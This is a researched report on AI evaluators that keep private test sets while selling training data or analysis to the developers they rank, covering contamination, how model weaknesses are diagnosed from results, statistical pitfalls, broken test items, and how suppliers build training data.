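# Evaluators that keep private test sets and sell training data to the developers they test

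## Private test sets and the firms that also sell training data

An AI evaluator is an organisation that tests models built by other organisations and reports the results, often as a public ranking, or leaderboard. Since about 2024, several evaluators have kept their test questions secret so that developers (the companies that train the models) cannot train on the questions. Some of these evaluators also sell training data, the material a model learns from, to the developers whose models they test.

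It makes business sense for a firm to both test models and sell training data. A firm that has seen a model fail at a task has a fair idea of what training data would help, and if it already pays lawyers or programmers to write test questions, it can pay them to write training material too. The problem is that the same firm then runs the test that outsiders use to judge whether the training worked.

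### How a test works, and what developers buy

A test is a list of items, each a question or task with an answer key or grading rule. The evaluator sends the questions to the model, usually through the same paid online interface (the API) that the developer's customers use, and grades the replies. For school arithmetic, a short program can pick the last number out of the reply and compare it with the key. A legal memo has no key, so the evaluator has experts write a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer meets, and a person or a second language model checks the memo against each one.

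A rubric can produce more than one kind of score. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data and runs a family of tests called APEX, reports two. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* defines the "mean score" as the average percentage of criteria the model meets, and "Pass@1" as the share of tasks on which it meets every criterion in a single attempt. A memo that meets eight of ten criteria counts as 80% in the mean score and as zero in Pass@1. Answers also vary between attempts, and Mercor runs each item of its own tests three or four times and pools the results, according to its *Benchmarking methodology*.

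The developers mostly buy material for post-training, which is all the training that follows a model's initial training on a very large body of text. The simplest product is the worked example, a sample prompt with an answer that a human expert wrote. SiliconANGLE's *AI training data startup AfterQuery nabs $30M investment* (2026) describes one supplier, AfterQuery, that adds a step-by-step account of the thinking behind each answer so that the model can apply the lesson to other tasks. Preference data consists of two or more answers to the same prompt and a record of which one people liked better. Suppliers also sell training tasks, each with a way to grade the model's attempt. They often place these tasks in a reinforcement-learning environment, a simulated workspace with tools and an automatic check, where the model practises and earns a reward for success.

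Analysis of a model's results differs from all of these things because it shows the developer where the model is weak but leaves them to make or buy the remedy. The distinction matters because people tend to lump the firms described below together as "evaluators that sell data", when they sell quite different mixtures.

### Why published tests lost credibility

In the early 2020s the field relied mainly on public tests, whose questions and answers anyone could download. Developers train their models on text from the web, where these tests were published. A model that has seen a question with its answer can repeat the answer without being able to work it out. This is a form of contamination, which occurs when information about a test gets into a model's training or its answers and raises the score without a matching rise in ability. Scale AI, a company known for labelling and writing data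 for AI developers, noted that a model may have memorised the test itself or trained on data that closely resembles it.

Scale's researchers tried to measure the damage by writing a new version of GSM8k, a famous public test of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) presented the new version, GSM1k, which has 1,205 problems. A model that had really learned arithmetic should do as well on GSM1k as on GSM8k.

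That inference holds only if the copy is no harder than GSM8k, and the team put most of its work into making sure of that. Human annotators looked at three GSM8k problems and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps, without help from any language model. They wrote 2,108 problems. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team removed every problem on which the two answers differed, about a third of the set. After an audit, the team also discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8k. Nineteen people who had not written any problems tried to pick out the one new problem among four old ones. They succeeded 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Fourteen others solved as many problems as they could in fifteen minutes and completed slightly more of the new ones (4.36 on average, against 4.07), so the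 copy was, if anything, a little easier.

Some models nevertheless did worse on the new problems than on the old ones, by as much as 8%. The Phi and Mistral families showed this gap at nearly every size. Phi-2, for instance, scored 6% lower, though it still solved more than half of the new problems, which it cannot have memorised. The leading models of the day, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no gap. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the view that strong models had learned to reason well enough that having seen the old questions made no difference. They point out that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and that the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the training data for its largest model alone.

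Memorising seems to explain only part of the gap. If it were the only cause, the models with the biggest gaps should also assign the highest probability to the exact wording of GSM8k. There was such a relationship, but it was loose: the paper gives a rank correlation of 0.36 in one place and a squared correlation of 0.36, which would be a stronger link, in another. One of the models with the largest gaps, a version of Mistral with extra training in mathematics, assigned the wording a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a developer may have collected training data similar to the test, or may have picked the final version of its model by its test score, neither of which requires copying a question. Data similar to a test is very close to what an evaluator with a data business could sell.

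The results are now dated. Scale queried the models between April and July 2024, on arithmetic that the best models had nearly mastered. The practice of keeping test sets private has lasted. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k unpublished, promised to release it by June 2025 at the latest, and urged other makers of tests to do something similar.

Test sets can be private to different degrees. With a fully public test, anyone can rerun the scoring and find mistakes in the answer key. With a partly private test, outsiders get a sample of the items, and perhaps the grading software, while the evaluator computes the official score on items it keeps back. With a fully private test, outsiders get only a description and a table of scores, and have to trust the evaluator for the rest. Even a fully private test is not completely secret. A commercial model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer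 receives the questions, though not the answers, every time the evaluator runs the test. Zhang and colleagues had to send the GSM1k questions to developers this way. They believed that model providers do not typically train on such traffic, but kept a few extra problems in reserve in case they were wrong.

### The arrangement in five steps

A cycle can develop when the same firm keeps a private test and sells training data. One skill that can illustrate this is noticing that information is missing and asking for it. *AfterQuery Behavior-First Model Training*, a note from Sacra, which researches private companies, describes a customer-service model that should ask for a missing order number. The figures below are invented to show how the steps fit together.

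1. **Test privately.** The evaluator runs the developer's model on 200 secret customer-service tasks. It completes 120.
2. **Sort the failures.** Staff read through the 80 failures and find 30 in which the customer had left out the order number and the model made one up or gave up.
3. **Make data.** Experts write several hundred new conversations, with other customers and other shops, in which some detail is missing and the right move is to ask. None of them repeats a test item.
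4. **Train.** The developer buys the conversations and uses them in post-training.
5. **Retest.** The evaluator runs the new model on its secret tasks. It now completes 145, and the evaluator publishes the higher score.

When an evaluator uses results on private items to decide what training data to make, those items form a diagnostic set. In this example, all 200 tasks have become part of a diagnostic set. An evaluator could also keep a sealed set of private items, whose results it uses only for measurement and never to guide data production. The new conversations may be same-recipe data, meaning that the firm made them with the same instructions, sources or people that produced the test, but without copying any test items.

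There is little public evidence of how often a firm finds a client's failures on its own private leaderboard and then sells that client training data to fix them. Scale, Mercor and AfterQuery all advertise both tests and training data, but none of their public descriptions of these products includes such a sale. Sacra comes closest, describing AfterQuery as a company that bundles training data, practice environments and evaluations into one loop. Sacra's *Benchmark Proliferation Threatens AfterQuery* adds that buyers may come to trust a vendor that can both test a model and generate the next round of training, but this is a market forecast and does not document any particular sale. AfterQuery itself advertises an article on how it helped the chip maker NVIDIA "hill-climb" GDPval, meaning gradually raise its score on that test. But GDPval is OpenAI's test, so the firm that sold the data did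 not write the questions.

### Data suppliers with their own leaderboards

Scale AI, an early example, opened the SEAL leaderboards on 29 May 2024, ranking models on coding, instruction following, mathematics and work in several languages. The mathematics ranking developed from GSM1k. Scale AI's *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024) presents the company as a "third-party model evaluator" and promises private datasets "that can't be gamed". Scale paid for the datasets and built them itself, and by default it ranks a model only the first time its developer encounters the questions. It also planned to have trusted outside organisations review the work.

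In the same announcement, Scale made its evaluation platform generally available to developers and other customers, who could use it to "analyze, understand, and iterate on" their models. Scale said it was well placed to solve, among other problems, the lack of good tools for using test results to improve a model without merely fitting it to the test (overfitting). From the first day, then, Scale offered a free ranking and a tool for finding weaknesses alongside its older business of supplying data. The announcement does not connect the data business with the other two or describe any separation between them.

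In June 2025 Meta took a 49% stake in Scale. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reported that the stake carried no votes and that the deal valued Scale at more than $29 billion. Other outlets put Meta's payment at $14.3 billion. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's new AI unit. As of 1 December 2026, according to Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026), he was both chairman of Scale and chief AI officer of Meta. Scale's GSM1k comparison had included Meta's Llama models along with those of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, so Meta now owns nearly half of a company that has graded both its models and its competitors'. The lack of votes limits what Meta can order Scale to do, but Meta still has an interest in how the company fares.

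Rival developers pulled back from Scale, at least at first, though Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) cites an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company had begun to do so before the deal because it wanted more specialised data than Scale was providing. It is less clear who buys from Scale now. Sina Finance names the accounting firm EY, the Mayo Clinic, Meta and the US Department of Defense, but no competitor of Meta's. However, Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, relays a Business Insider story from early December and describes the unit that lost the jobs as working for the biggest laboratories, "including OpenAI and Google". Either some of that work continued or resumed, or the description is out of date.

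The data business is becoming a smaller part of Scale. Scale's revenue rose from $870 million to just under $1 billion in 2025, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI's Business After Meta's Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026), but its management had by then moved investment towards building AI applications for large companies and public bodies. Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, expected the applications business to overtake the data business within 18 months of July 2026. Scale says it is still investing in data for AI laboratories, and it still makes tests. Mercor's list of the tests it runs includes one from Scale on understanding large codebases, released in May 2026.

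Mercor is now the clearer case of a supplier with its own tests. Its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) passed $1 billion early in 2026. Its first APEX test, released in September 2025, covers four jobs: investment banking associate, management consultant, lawyer at a large firm and primary care physician. *The AI Productivity Index* (2025) describes an extended version, which has 400 tasks and a larger held-out set, the part Mercor keeps back for scoring. In January 2026 Mercor released APEX-SWE, a set of 200 software engineering tasks that it wrote with the company Cognition, and in March it added 100 accounting tasks.

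APEX-Agents, also from January 2026, tests longer tasks in law, consulting and banking. Professionals spent five to ten days building each of 33 "worlds", sets of files from an imagined client project. They then wrote tasks that a model can finish only by working through the files with ordinary office software. In late 2026, the leading models met about two thirds of the criteria in law and consulting and 56% in investment banking.

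It is unclear whether APEX-Agents is a private test. Mercor says on one page both that all 480 tasks are openly available and that the full task set stays private so that nobody can train on it. Its methodology page lists 240 tasks, half that number. The simplest explanation would be that Mercor published half of the tasks and scores models on the other half, but Mercor does not say so. Readers would need to know which tasks are private to judge how far to trust the leaderboard.

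Mercor says openly, in the FAQ below its leaderboard, that it licenses ready-made datasets "built by the same expert network", and it presents this shared origin as a selling point. The catalogue has more than 50,000 tasks in over 30 fields, with samples available the same day. These are training tasks in the strict sense, meaning tasks for a model to practise on, and there are about forty times as many as in all four APEX tests combined. If "the same expert network" means that the people who write the tests also write the practice tasks, or that both groups work to the same instructions, the catalogue is same-recipe data for the APEX tests.

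AfterQuery is smaller and sells the widest range of products. In April 2026 it raised $30 million at a $300 million valuation, with annual recurring revenue above $100 million. It claims "every leading AI lab" as a customer and draws on nearly 100,000 programmers, lawyers and other professionals. According to SiliconANGLE, it sells worked examples, recordings of how programmers find bugs, simulated workstations where a model can practise office work, and evaluation suites that measure how well a round of training went. AfterQuery also runs four leaderboards, on software engineering, quantitative trading, web application development and financial analysis. Its public catalogue does not mark any of the four as private, so it may not keep a private test set, but it is included here because it sells training data and ranks models.

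### A leaderboard that sells analysis

Arena, formerly LMArena, by contrast, started with a ranking and looked for something to sell afterwards. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a question, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one, and Arena turns the votes into a ranking. Strictly speaking, Arena has no private test set, because the public writes new questions every day. It is included here because its ranking matters so much to the developers who pay it.

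In September 2025 LMArena launched a paid service, AI Evaluations. LMArena said the service included in-depth evaluations based on its users' feedback, representative samples of that feedback, and a contractual deadline for delivering results. The customers are developers and other businesses that want to know how their models do with real people. Annualised revenue had reached $30 million by December and $100 million by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar* (2026). The company's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, concedes that customers pay for what they use, so the figure does not represent subscriptions that renew automatically.

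The main product is therefore analysis, and the announcement mentions no training tasks. SiliconANGLE (2026) explains that customers can use the samples to verify the numbers. But conversations with votes attached also have the form of preference data, so a developer could presumably learn from them too. LMArena's announcement doesn't give the size of the samples, which would determine whether they amount to an audit (a few hundred votes) or a dataset (a few hundred thousand). Arena tells its users that it may share their conversations with model providers in private evaluations.

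Angelopoulos has described Arena as competing "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale, meaning the money that developers set aside to improve their models after the first stage of training. Sacra's *Arena Early Revenue from Labs and Enterprises* lists "expert data" and testing environments among the things Arena says its customers want. Selling these would move Arena much closer to Mercor's position, but a phrase in an investor note is slight evidence that Arena already sells them.

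When LMArena began charging, it promised to evaluate every model by the same method, whether or not the developer was a customer, and to keep the public ranking free.

### A ranking site that licenses its data

Design Arena also uses public voting, in its case to compare models' designs. A user asks for something, several models produce versions of it, and the user chooses between them in pairs. The site opened in July 2025 with eight models and around 3,000 users, approached its first business customers that September, and had roughly 5.3 million users by August 2026. Sacra's *Design Arena* estimates its annualised revenue at $60 million in July 2026, nearly all of it from a small number of large contracts with AI developers. This outside estimate deserves less weight than a figure from the company would.

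According to Sacra, developers pay Design Arena for four things: private evaluations of their models, benchmarking on launch day, diagnostic analysis and preference data. The preference data is the important difference from Arena, which provides a sample of votes as supporting evidence for its analysis, while Design Arena sells the votes as a product. Sacra's *Design Arena high-margin data products* describes what a single request produces: a design for the user, several votes, a small change in the ranking, a reusable prompt and a record of how the model used its tools. Design Arena can later package all of this for its developer clients. Sacra's *Design Arena conflict of interest* calls this position a "structural tension", since the main paying customers are the developers whose products the site ranks.

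Design Arena's own *Privacy Notice* (2026), last updated on 7 June, supports the claim that the company collects user data. It lists prompts, outputs, images and videos among the user content that the company may process. The evidence for the licensing is Sacra's description, which is plausible and fits the revenue, but Sacra is an outsider and neither side has published the contracts.

### Evaluators with no training data to sell

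Before September 2025, Arena ranked the same developers' models by the same kind of vote and had no commercial product. Its ranking could still be wrong, and developers could still try to please the voters, but Arena earned nothing from helping them do it.

An evaluator can also sell only testing. Sacra describes Vals AI in roughly these terms, as a vendor of customised testing for law and other professional fields. The description doesn't mention training data, but that omission is not a commitment from Vals AI never to sell any. If a firm did keep such a commitment, the cycle would stop after the second step. In the example of the missing order number, the evaluator could still report that 30 of the 80 failures had the same cause, but the developer would have to commission its practice conversations from a supplier who had never seen the test.

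## Finding a model's weaknesses from its results on a private test

In the order-number example, the evaluator's staff read 80 failures and found that 30 had the same cause. Whether missing information is a particular weakness depends on how many of the test's 200 tasks lacked an order number. If 75 did, the model failed 40% of them, the same rate as on the whole test, but if only 35 did, it failed 30 of 35. To diagnose a weakness, the evaluator therefore needs a table of every item, passed or failed, that notes what each one requires. It can then look for groups of items that the model fails unusually often.

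### Ways of grouping the items

The simplest way to find a model's weaknesses is to have the people who write the test items tag each one with a skill from a fixed list. Some developers keep similar lists for their own use. A Chinese industry report, 虎嗅's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), relays a researcher's account of a team that divided its model into twenty-odd basic abilities and 80 to 90 fields of use, drew them as a "capability tree", and added training data branch by branch. But a fixed list limits which weaknesses an evaluator can find. For example, a model that overlooks exceptions might lose marks in both law and programming, and a table by subject would show two mediocre scores but not their common cause.

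An evaluator can also sort wrong answers by the kind of mistake. *VADE* (2026), which describes a system for making tasks from professional sources, has a judge check each finance answer for six kinds of mistake: claims the sources don't support, contradictions within the answer, missing outputs, the wrong period or population, calculation or unit errors, and misused professional concepts. To fail an answer on a check, the judge must identify the statement, the evidence or requirement it conflicts with, and the resulting error. Knowing the kind of mistake is more useful to a data supplier than knowing the topic, since a wrong unit and a misunderstood accounting rule call for different training data.

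An evaluator that tests many models can compare their results. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) grouped test items by which models failed them. It took results for 18 models on 2,664 items from six public tests, kept the 1,253 that at least one leading model had failed, and represented each as a row of 18 passes and fails. A clustering program then grouped similar rows, giving a little weight to the items' wording. Of the 25 resulting groups, 87% mixed items from different tests.

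Saban then tested whether the groups help find a new model's weaknesses. He left out one model at a time, built the groups from the other 17, and used a small sample of items to rank the missing model's weaknesses. With 50 items spread across the groups, the estimated ranking agreed well with the true one (a Kendall's tau of 0.81, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation), compared with 0.34 for 50 random items. The advantage had almost disappeared by 500 items. Over half of the pass/fail entries were also missing, so Saban had to fill them in with each model's average. With a private test, only the evaluator could run this analysis, because each developer sees at most its own model's results.

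Rubrics can show a model's weaknesses in more detail because each criterion is scored separately. In *PRBench*, a Scale AI project, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) published 1,100 law and finance tasks with 19,356 criteria written by professionals. They identified the skill each criterion requires, grouped similar skills into a tree and scored each model on each group. In a group on corporate and international tax law, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.64 and xAI's Grok-4 scored 0.16. In a finance group, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.34 and the best model scored 0.76.

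These scores depend on who applies the criteria. Two experts who graded the same answers agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The language model Scale chose as its judge agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. Averaging over criteria can also hide a fatal mistake. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) grades spreadsheet financial models on 56 separate points and adds eight automatic checks, because a workbook whose balance sheet doesn't balance is unusable however well it does on everything else.

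In *State of Data*, a talk at a conference for AI engineers, Cai (2026) described two models with similar total scores and opposite weaknesses. His private finance test has three tasks from three vendors: reconciling a company's recurring revenue, writing a valuation memo for a debt-financed takeover, and proposing a pair of trades for a hedge fund. Programs check the parts that have definite answers, and a language model judges the rest. OpenAI's GPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored within three points of each other on the same task, but GPT 5.5 was better at the arithmetic and Opus 4.8 was better at the method. Someone who saw only the totals might sell both developers the same data, but the scores on individual criteria suggest that Opus 4.8 needs practice in calculation and GPT 5.5 needs practice in financial method.

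The talk omits details needed to reproduce this result, including the rubric's scale, the exact model versions, the number of runs and how the judge was set up. Without them, it is hard to tell whether the opposite failures would appear again if the test were repeated. Cai also uses the analysis in a report for AI laboratories on practice environments, so he has a commercial interest in the idea that totals mislead. However, he also criticises suppliers who build hard tests to create demand for their data. The example is best treated as an illustration of what a rubric can reveal.

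### EvalTree: from results to a written list

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, automated the whole process. Their program takes a model's result on every item and produces a "weakness profile", a list of skills in plain English at which the model does badly. It works like this:

1. A language model reads each item with its solution and writes a phrase for the skill required, such as "analyzing geometric relationships using trigonometric principles". It leaves out the details of the item.
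2. Another program turns each phrase into a list of numbers (an embedding), so that phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. A clustering algorithm splits the items into between two and ten groups, choosing the number that separates them best. It then splits each group again, and so on, until it has a tree with the whole test at the root and single items as the leaves.
4. A language model works back up the tree and writes a description of each group, or node, from the descriptions of the groups inside it.
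5. The program computes the model's accuracy at every node and tests whether it is significantly below a threshold that the user has chosen.
6. Starting from the root, the program looks for weak nodes to put in the profile. It lists a node if the node fails the test and so do all the sizeable groups directly inside it. Otherwise it looks further down.

Step 6 keeps the entries from being too broad. If a model is bad at algebra overall but fine at basic operations, its weakness may be abstract algebra, and the profile should list that instead.

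Step 5 uses a binomial test to calculate how likely the model would be to get so few items right if its true accuracy were equal to the threshold. By default, a node counts as weak if that probability is below 5%. A node with few items counts as weak only if the model's accuracy on it is far below the threshold. With a threshold of 40%, a node with 20 items counts as weak if the model got 3 or fewer right (15%), while a node with 100 items counts as weak if it got 31 or fewer right (31%).

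To test whether the profiles were correct, Zeng and colleagues simulated a model with ten known weaknesses on MATH, a public test of competition mathematics. In one simulation, an average of 71% of the items under each EvalTree entry belonged to one of these weaknesses, compared with 48% and 35% for two earlier methods. The earlier methods covered more of the weaknesses (95% and nearly 100%, against EvalTree's 81%), but their entries were so broad that they also included many items outside those weaknesses.

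Zeng and colleagues also trained models on new problems aimed at their diagnosed weaknesses. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small Meta model, for MATH, and a small DeepSeek coding model for DS-1000, a test of data-science programming. They diagnosed each model on one part of its test and kept the rest to measure the effect of training. With the threshold at 40%, the profiles listed nine weaknesses in mathematics and five in programming. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, then wrote 128 problems with answers for each profile. Training on these raised accuracy from 48.70% to 52.42% on MATH and from 29.20% to 36.90% on DS-1000, averaged over five training runs.

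The team also trained on 128 untargeted problems, which GPT-4o mini had written from a general description of MATH. The gain was about 1.5 points, 2.5 times smaller than with the targeted data, so the profile did contain useful information about what to teach. However, GPT-4o mini saw five items from the diagnostic part each time it wrote a problem, and the final measurement used items from the same test. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the models got better at mathematics or programming in general. An evaluator that copied the procedure with a private test would show its secret items to the system that writes the training data. The result for programming also depended on how the tree was built, since a different clustering method reached only 33.36%.

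A later comparison on other tests was less favourable to EvalTree. In *CRAFT*, another Scale project, Gupta, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a tree from rubric criteria, whereas EvalTree uses whole test items. They made training data from each method's diagnosis for four small models in law and finance, and measured the results on 13 separate tests. The EvalTree data beat untargeted data from the same field in only five of the eight combinations of model and field, while the CRAFT data came first in seven. Some of the gaps are small, and the error ranges cover repeated answers from one trained model but not repeated training, so training again could reorder the close results.

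### Weaknesses that come from chance

EvalTree runs its statistical test at every node, and each additional test makes it more likely that a low score caused by bad luck will be reported as a weakness. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they don't correct for this and leave users to allow for it when choosing the threshold.

A simple calculation shows how large the problem can be. Suppose a private test covers 20 skills with 20 items each, and the model's true accuracy is 70% on every skill. If the evaluator wrote thousands more items for any of the skills, the model would get 70% of them right. It has no particular weakness. But with only 20 items, the measured accuracy for a skill will usually be somewhat off. The typical size of the error is the standard error:

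SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20) ≈ 0.10, or about 10 points

Here p is the true accuracy and n is the number of items. Among 20 independent results, the lowest is on average about 1.87 standard errors below the mean:

lowest score ≈ 70 − 1.87 × 10.2 ≈ 51%

By the same reasoning, the highest-scoring skill will show about 89%. If an evaluator reported the five lowest-scoring skills as weaknesses, their average accuracy would be about 58%, and all five would be on the list only by chance.

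Now suppose the evaluator writes 20 fresh items for the skill that scored 51%. The model will get about 70% of them right, with no training at all. Statisticians call this regression to the mean: a result that someone picked out because it was extreme will usually be less extreme the next time. If the developer had bought training data for that skill in the meantime, it would see a rise of 19 points and would naturally credit the data. (On the original 20 items, the score would recover less. Luck in the model's answers would even out, but if the items happened to be hard ones, they would still be hard.)

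Models are better at some skills than others, so the lowest-scoring skill is probably below average, but it is unlikely to be as far below average as its score is.

The most direct remedy is to use more items. With 100 per skill, the standard error falls to 4.6 points and the lowest score among the 20 skills would be about 61%. But that takes 2,000 items, five times as many as in Mercor's extended APEX test, and experts have to write them. Running the same items several times costs less but also helps less, because it averages out luck in the answers but not in the choice of items. It can also make the results look more certain than they are. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives methods for calculating standard errors on tests like these, and *evalci* (2026) packages them as software. *evalci* also notes that an error estimate that accounts for repeated runs can be more than three times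 the usual one.

The evaluator can also correct for the number of skills it examines. A model with a true accuracy of 70% has a 4.8% chance of getting 10 or fewer of 20 items right on a given skill, so reporting a weakness at that score meets a 5% threshold for false alarms. Across 20 skills, however, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to 0.25% per skill, and the evaluator would report a weakness only if the model got 7 or fewer items right. The chance of any false alarm drops below 3%, but the evaluator would also miss most real weaknesses, because a model with a true accuracy of 50% on a skill would score that low only 13% of the time. With 100 items per skill, the corrected test would detect this weakness about 90% of the time, so the correction works well only with more items.

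Comparing every pair of models multiplies the number of tests again, since 18 models make 153 pairs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier work in which uncorrected pairwise tests gave unstable rankings. *evalci* reanalysed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correction.

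A cheaper remedy is to confirm suspected weaknesses on new items. The evaluator treats the first list as guesses, writes new items only for the skills on it, and estimates the model's accuracy from those items alone. Testing five suspected skills with 40 items each would take 200 new items. Zeng and colleagues did something similar with items they had kept back, and the model's accuracy on those that fell under a listed weakness was generally below the threshold. This is stronger evidence for EvalTree's reliability on MATH, where it had 4,000 items, than on a private test with a few hundred. The new items become part of the diagnostic set, so they can't also serve as a sealed set.

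CRAFT excludes nodes with 30 or fewer criteria, which removes the smallest samples. But it starts with a strict pass-rate cutoff and relaxes it until it has found a set number of weak nodes. A rule like that would find that many weaknesses even for the model in the example, which has none. The criteria are also less independent than separate test items, since several may come from the same answer, and one bad answer can fail them all.

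### Faulty items that look like weaknesses

An item can also be wrong. If the answer key contains a mistake, or a grading program rejects good answers, a capable model will fail the item every time. More runs or a correction for multiple comparisons won't help, because the failure isn't due to chance.

The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a public programming test that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that passes hidden software tests. OpenAI selected the 500 tasks after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models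 or from flaws in the test.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem the engineers flagged. The audit found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required details that the instructions never mentioned. For example, one task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for extra features. One task described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. Models often fixed the described bug and then failed the tests for the other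 two. The remaining seven tasks had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and advised other developers to do the same, partly because of these faults and partly because of contamination. The 59.4% figure covers only tasks that o3 struggled with, so the share in the whole test could be much lower. But the 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16.4% of the test, and the best model at the time was failing 19.1% of it. Someone studying that model's failures to decide what to teach it could have spent most of their time on broken tasks.

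Broken test items become more misleading as models improve, because they make up a larger share of the failures. Suppose 5% of the items in a private test are broken and every model fails them. They account for a sixth of the failures of a model that scores 70%, and half the failures of a model that scores 90%. If the broken items share a topic, as they might if one person wrote them, they will show up as a group with very low accuracy, which is the pattern an evaluator looks for when diagnosing weaknesses. Training data made to fix that apparent weakness would be wasted at best, and at worst would teach the model to guess what the test's author had in mind.

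OpenAI recommended another public test, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, then withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Software agents under human supervision judged 200 of these broken, and a separate group of engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. Some tasks had the opposite fault from the ones described above. Their tests checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass, which hides a model's real weaknesses.

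Human graders can create false weaknesses as well. When Zeng and colleagues ran EvalTree on votes from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), they found a group of sensitive conversations in which GPT-4 ranked well below much weaker models. In this group, 19.5% of requests were toxic, compared with 4.7% overall. GPT-4 tended to refuse these requests, and voters preferred the models that complied. When only one of the two answers in a conversation from this group was toxic, voters chose it 87% of the time. A supplier that treated the low ranking as a real weakness would have made training data that taught GPT-4 to write toxic answers.

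### What the developer cannot check

Both of OpenAI's audits depended on complete access to the items. The reviewers read the problem descriptions, tests and reference solutions, and in the second audit the agents could also run the tests and read the models' attempts. Zeng and colleagues likewise found the false weakness in Chatbot Arena because they could read the conversations. Akyürek and colleagues published all 1,100 of their tasks and kept only a separate set private, so anyone who doubts a weakness they report can look at the criteria behind it.

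With a private test, the developer may be able to find the questions and the model's replies in its own traffic, but it doesn't have the answer keys, the rubrics or the judge's decisions. If the evaluator reports a weakness in international tax law, the developer can't check whether those items concern tax law, whether the expected answers are correct, or whether the judge applied the criteria properly.

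Without revealing any items, the evaluator could report how many items each weakness is based on, how many skills it examined before choosing the ones on the list, the margins of error, and whether the weakness appeared again on new items. A developer who trusted those figures could tell whether it was looking at something like the 20-skill example. The figures wouldn't reveal a faulty answer key or a rubric that penalises good answers, because new items from the same writers might well have the same faults. Someone has to read the items to find those faults, and with a fully private test only the evaluator's own staff or a reviewer it lets in can do that.

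## Making training data for the weaknesses found, and how much it helps

Suppose the evaluator in the customer-service example has confirmed on new items that the model makes up an order number or gives up when the number is missing. Someone now has to turn that finding into training data.

### From a weakness to a finished product

The work starts with a specification, which needs more detail than "teach the model to ask". A model trained only on conversations with missing details may well learn to question every customer, so the specification should also include ordinary conversations and some in which the model could find the number itself in the customer's account. It also sets out how many conversations of each kind to write, which details to leave out and what counts as success.

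The supplier then finds people who know the work, which is fairly easy for a shop's help desk and much harder for tax law. Chirag Mahapatra, a vice-president at Mercor, told the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅) that hiring an engineer who writes good Python is no longer enough, because the training data must also show how that person gets different tools working together inside a customer-management system. Experts are the main cost. Huxiu's *Kimi实习生开公司，估值快200亿了* (2026) puts part-time pay at 500 to 1,000 yuan (about US$70 to $140) an hour and reports that 60–70% of a supplier's income goes to the contractors who do the annotation.

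The experts may write worked examples or rubrics, depending on how the developer plans to train the model. Here, the answer in a worked example might be a single sentence asking for the number, while a rubric has to work for any reply. In the TMTPost interview *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？*, Yunzhong He, who is responsible for post-training and evaluation research at Scale AI, compares a rubric to a professor's marking scheme. A teaching assistant who knows less than the professor can still use the scheme to mark papers, and a fairly weak model can likewise use a rubric to grade a stronger one. Some tasks need 40 or 50 criteria, a few need more than 100, and the price rises with the number of criteria.

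A reinforcement-learning environment takes the most work to build. For the missing order number, it might contain a copy of the shop's order system, a simulated customer who gives the number only when asked, and a program that checks whether the refund went to the right order. The program has to check the refund itself, because a model can report success after refunding the wrong person. The environment also has to reset after every attempt and keep data separate when thousands of attempts run at once. Many suppliers still deliver something simpler, a recording of the steps a person took. A recording can't show the model what would have happened if it had tried different steps.

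Some suppliers buy old business records to make environments more realistic. One Chinese company, Humanlaya, looks for bankrupt firms that had about 100 employees at their peak, and rebuilds the links between their emails, chats and support tickets. These records show what employees did but seldom why, so experts have to fill in the reasons. Cai prefers records of real work to exercises that experts invent, and alleges that suppliers routinely sell those exercises as real work. A buyer would need to see where the material came from to tell the two apart.

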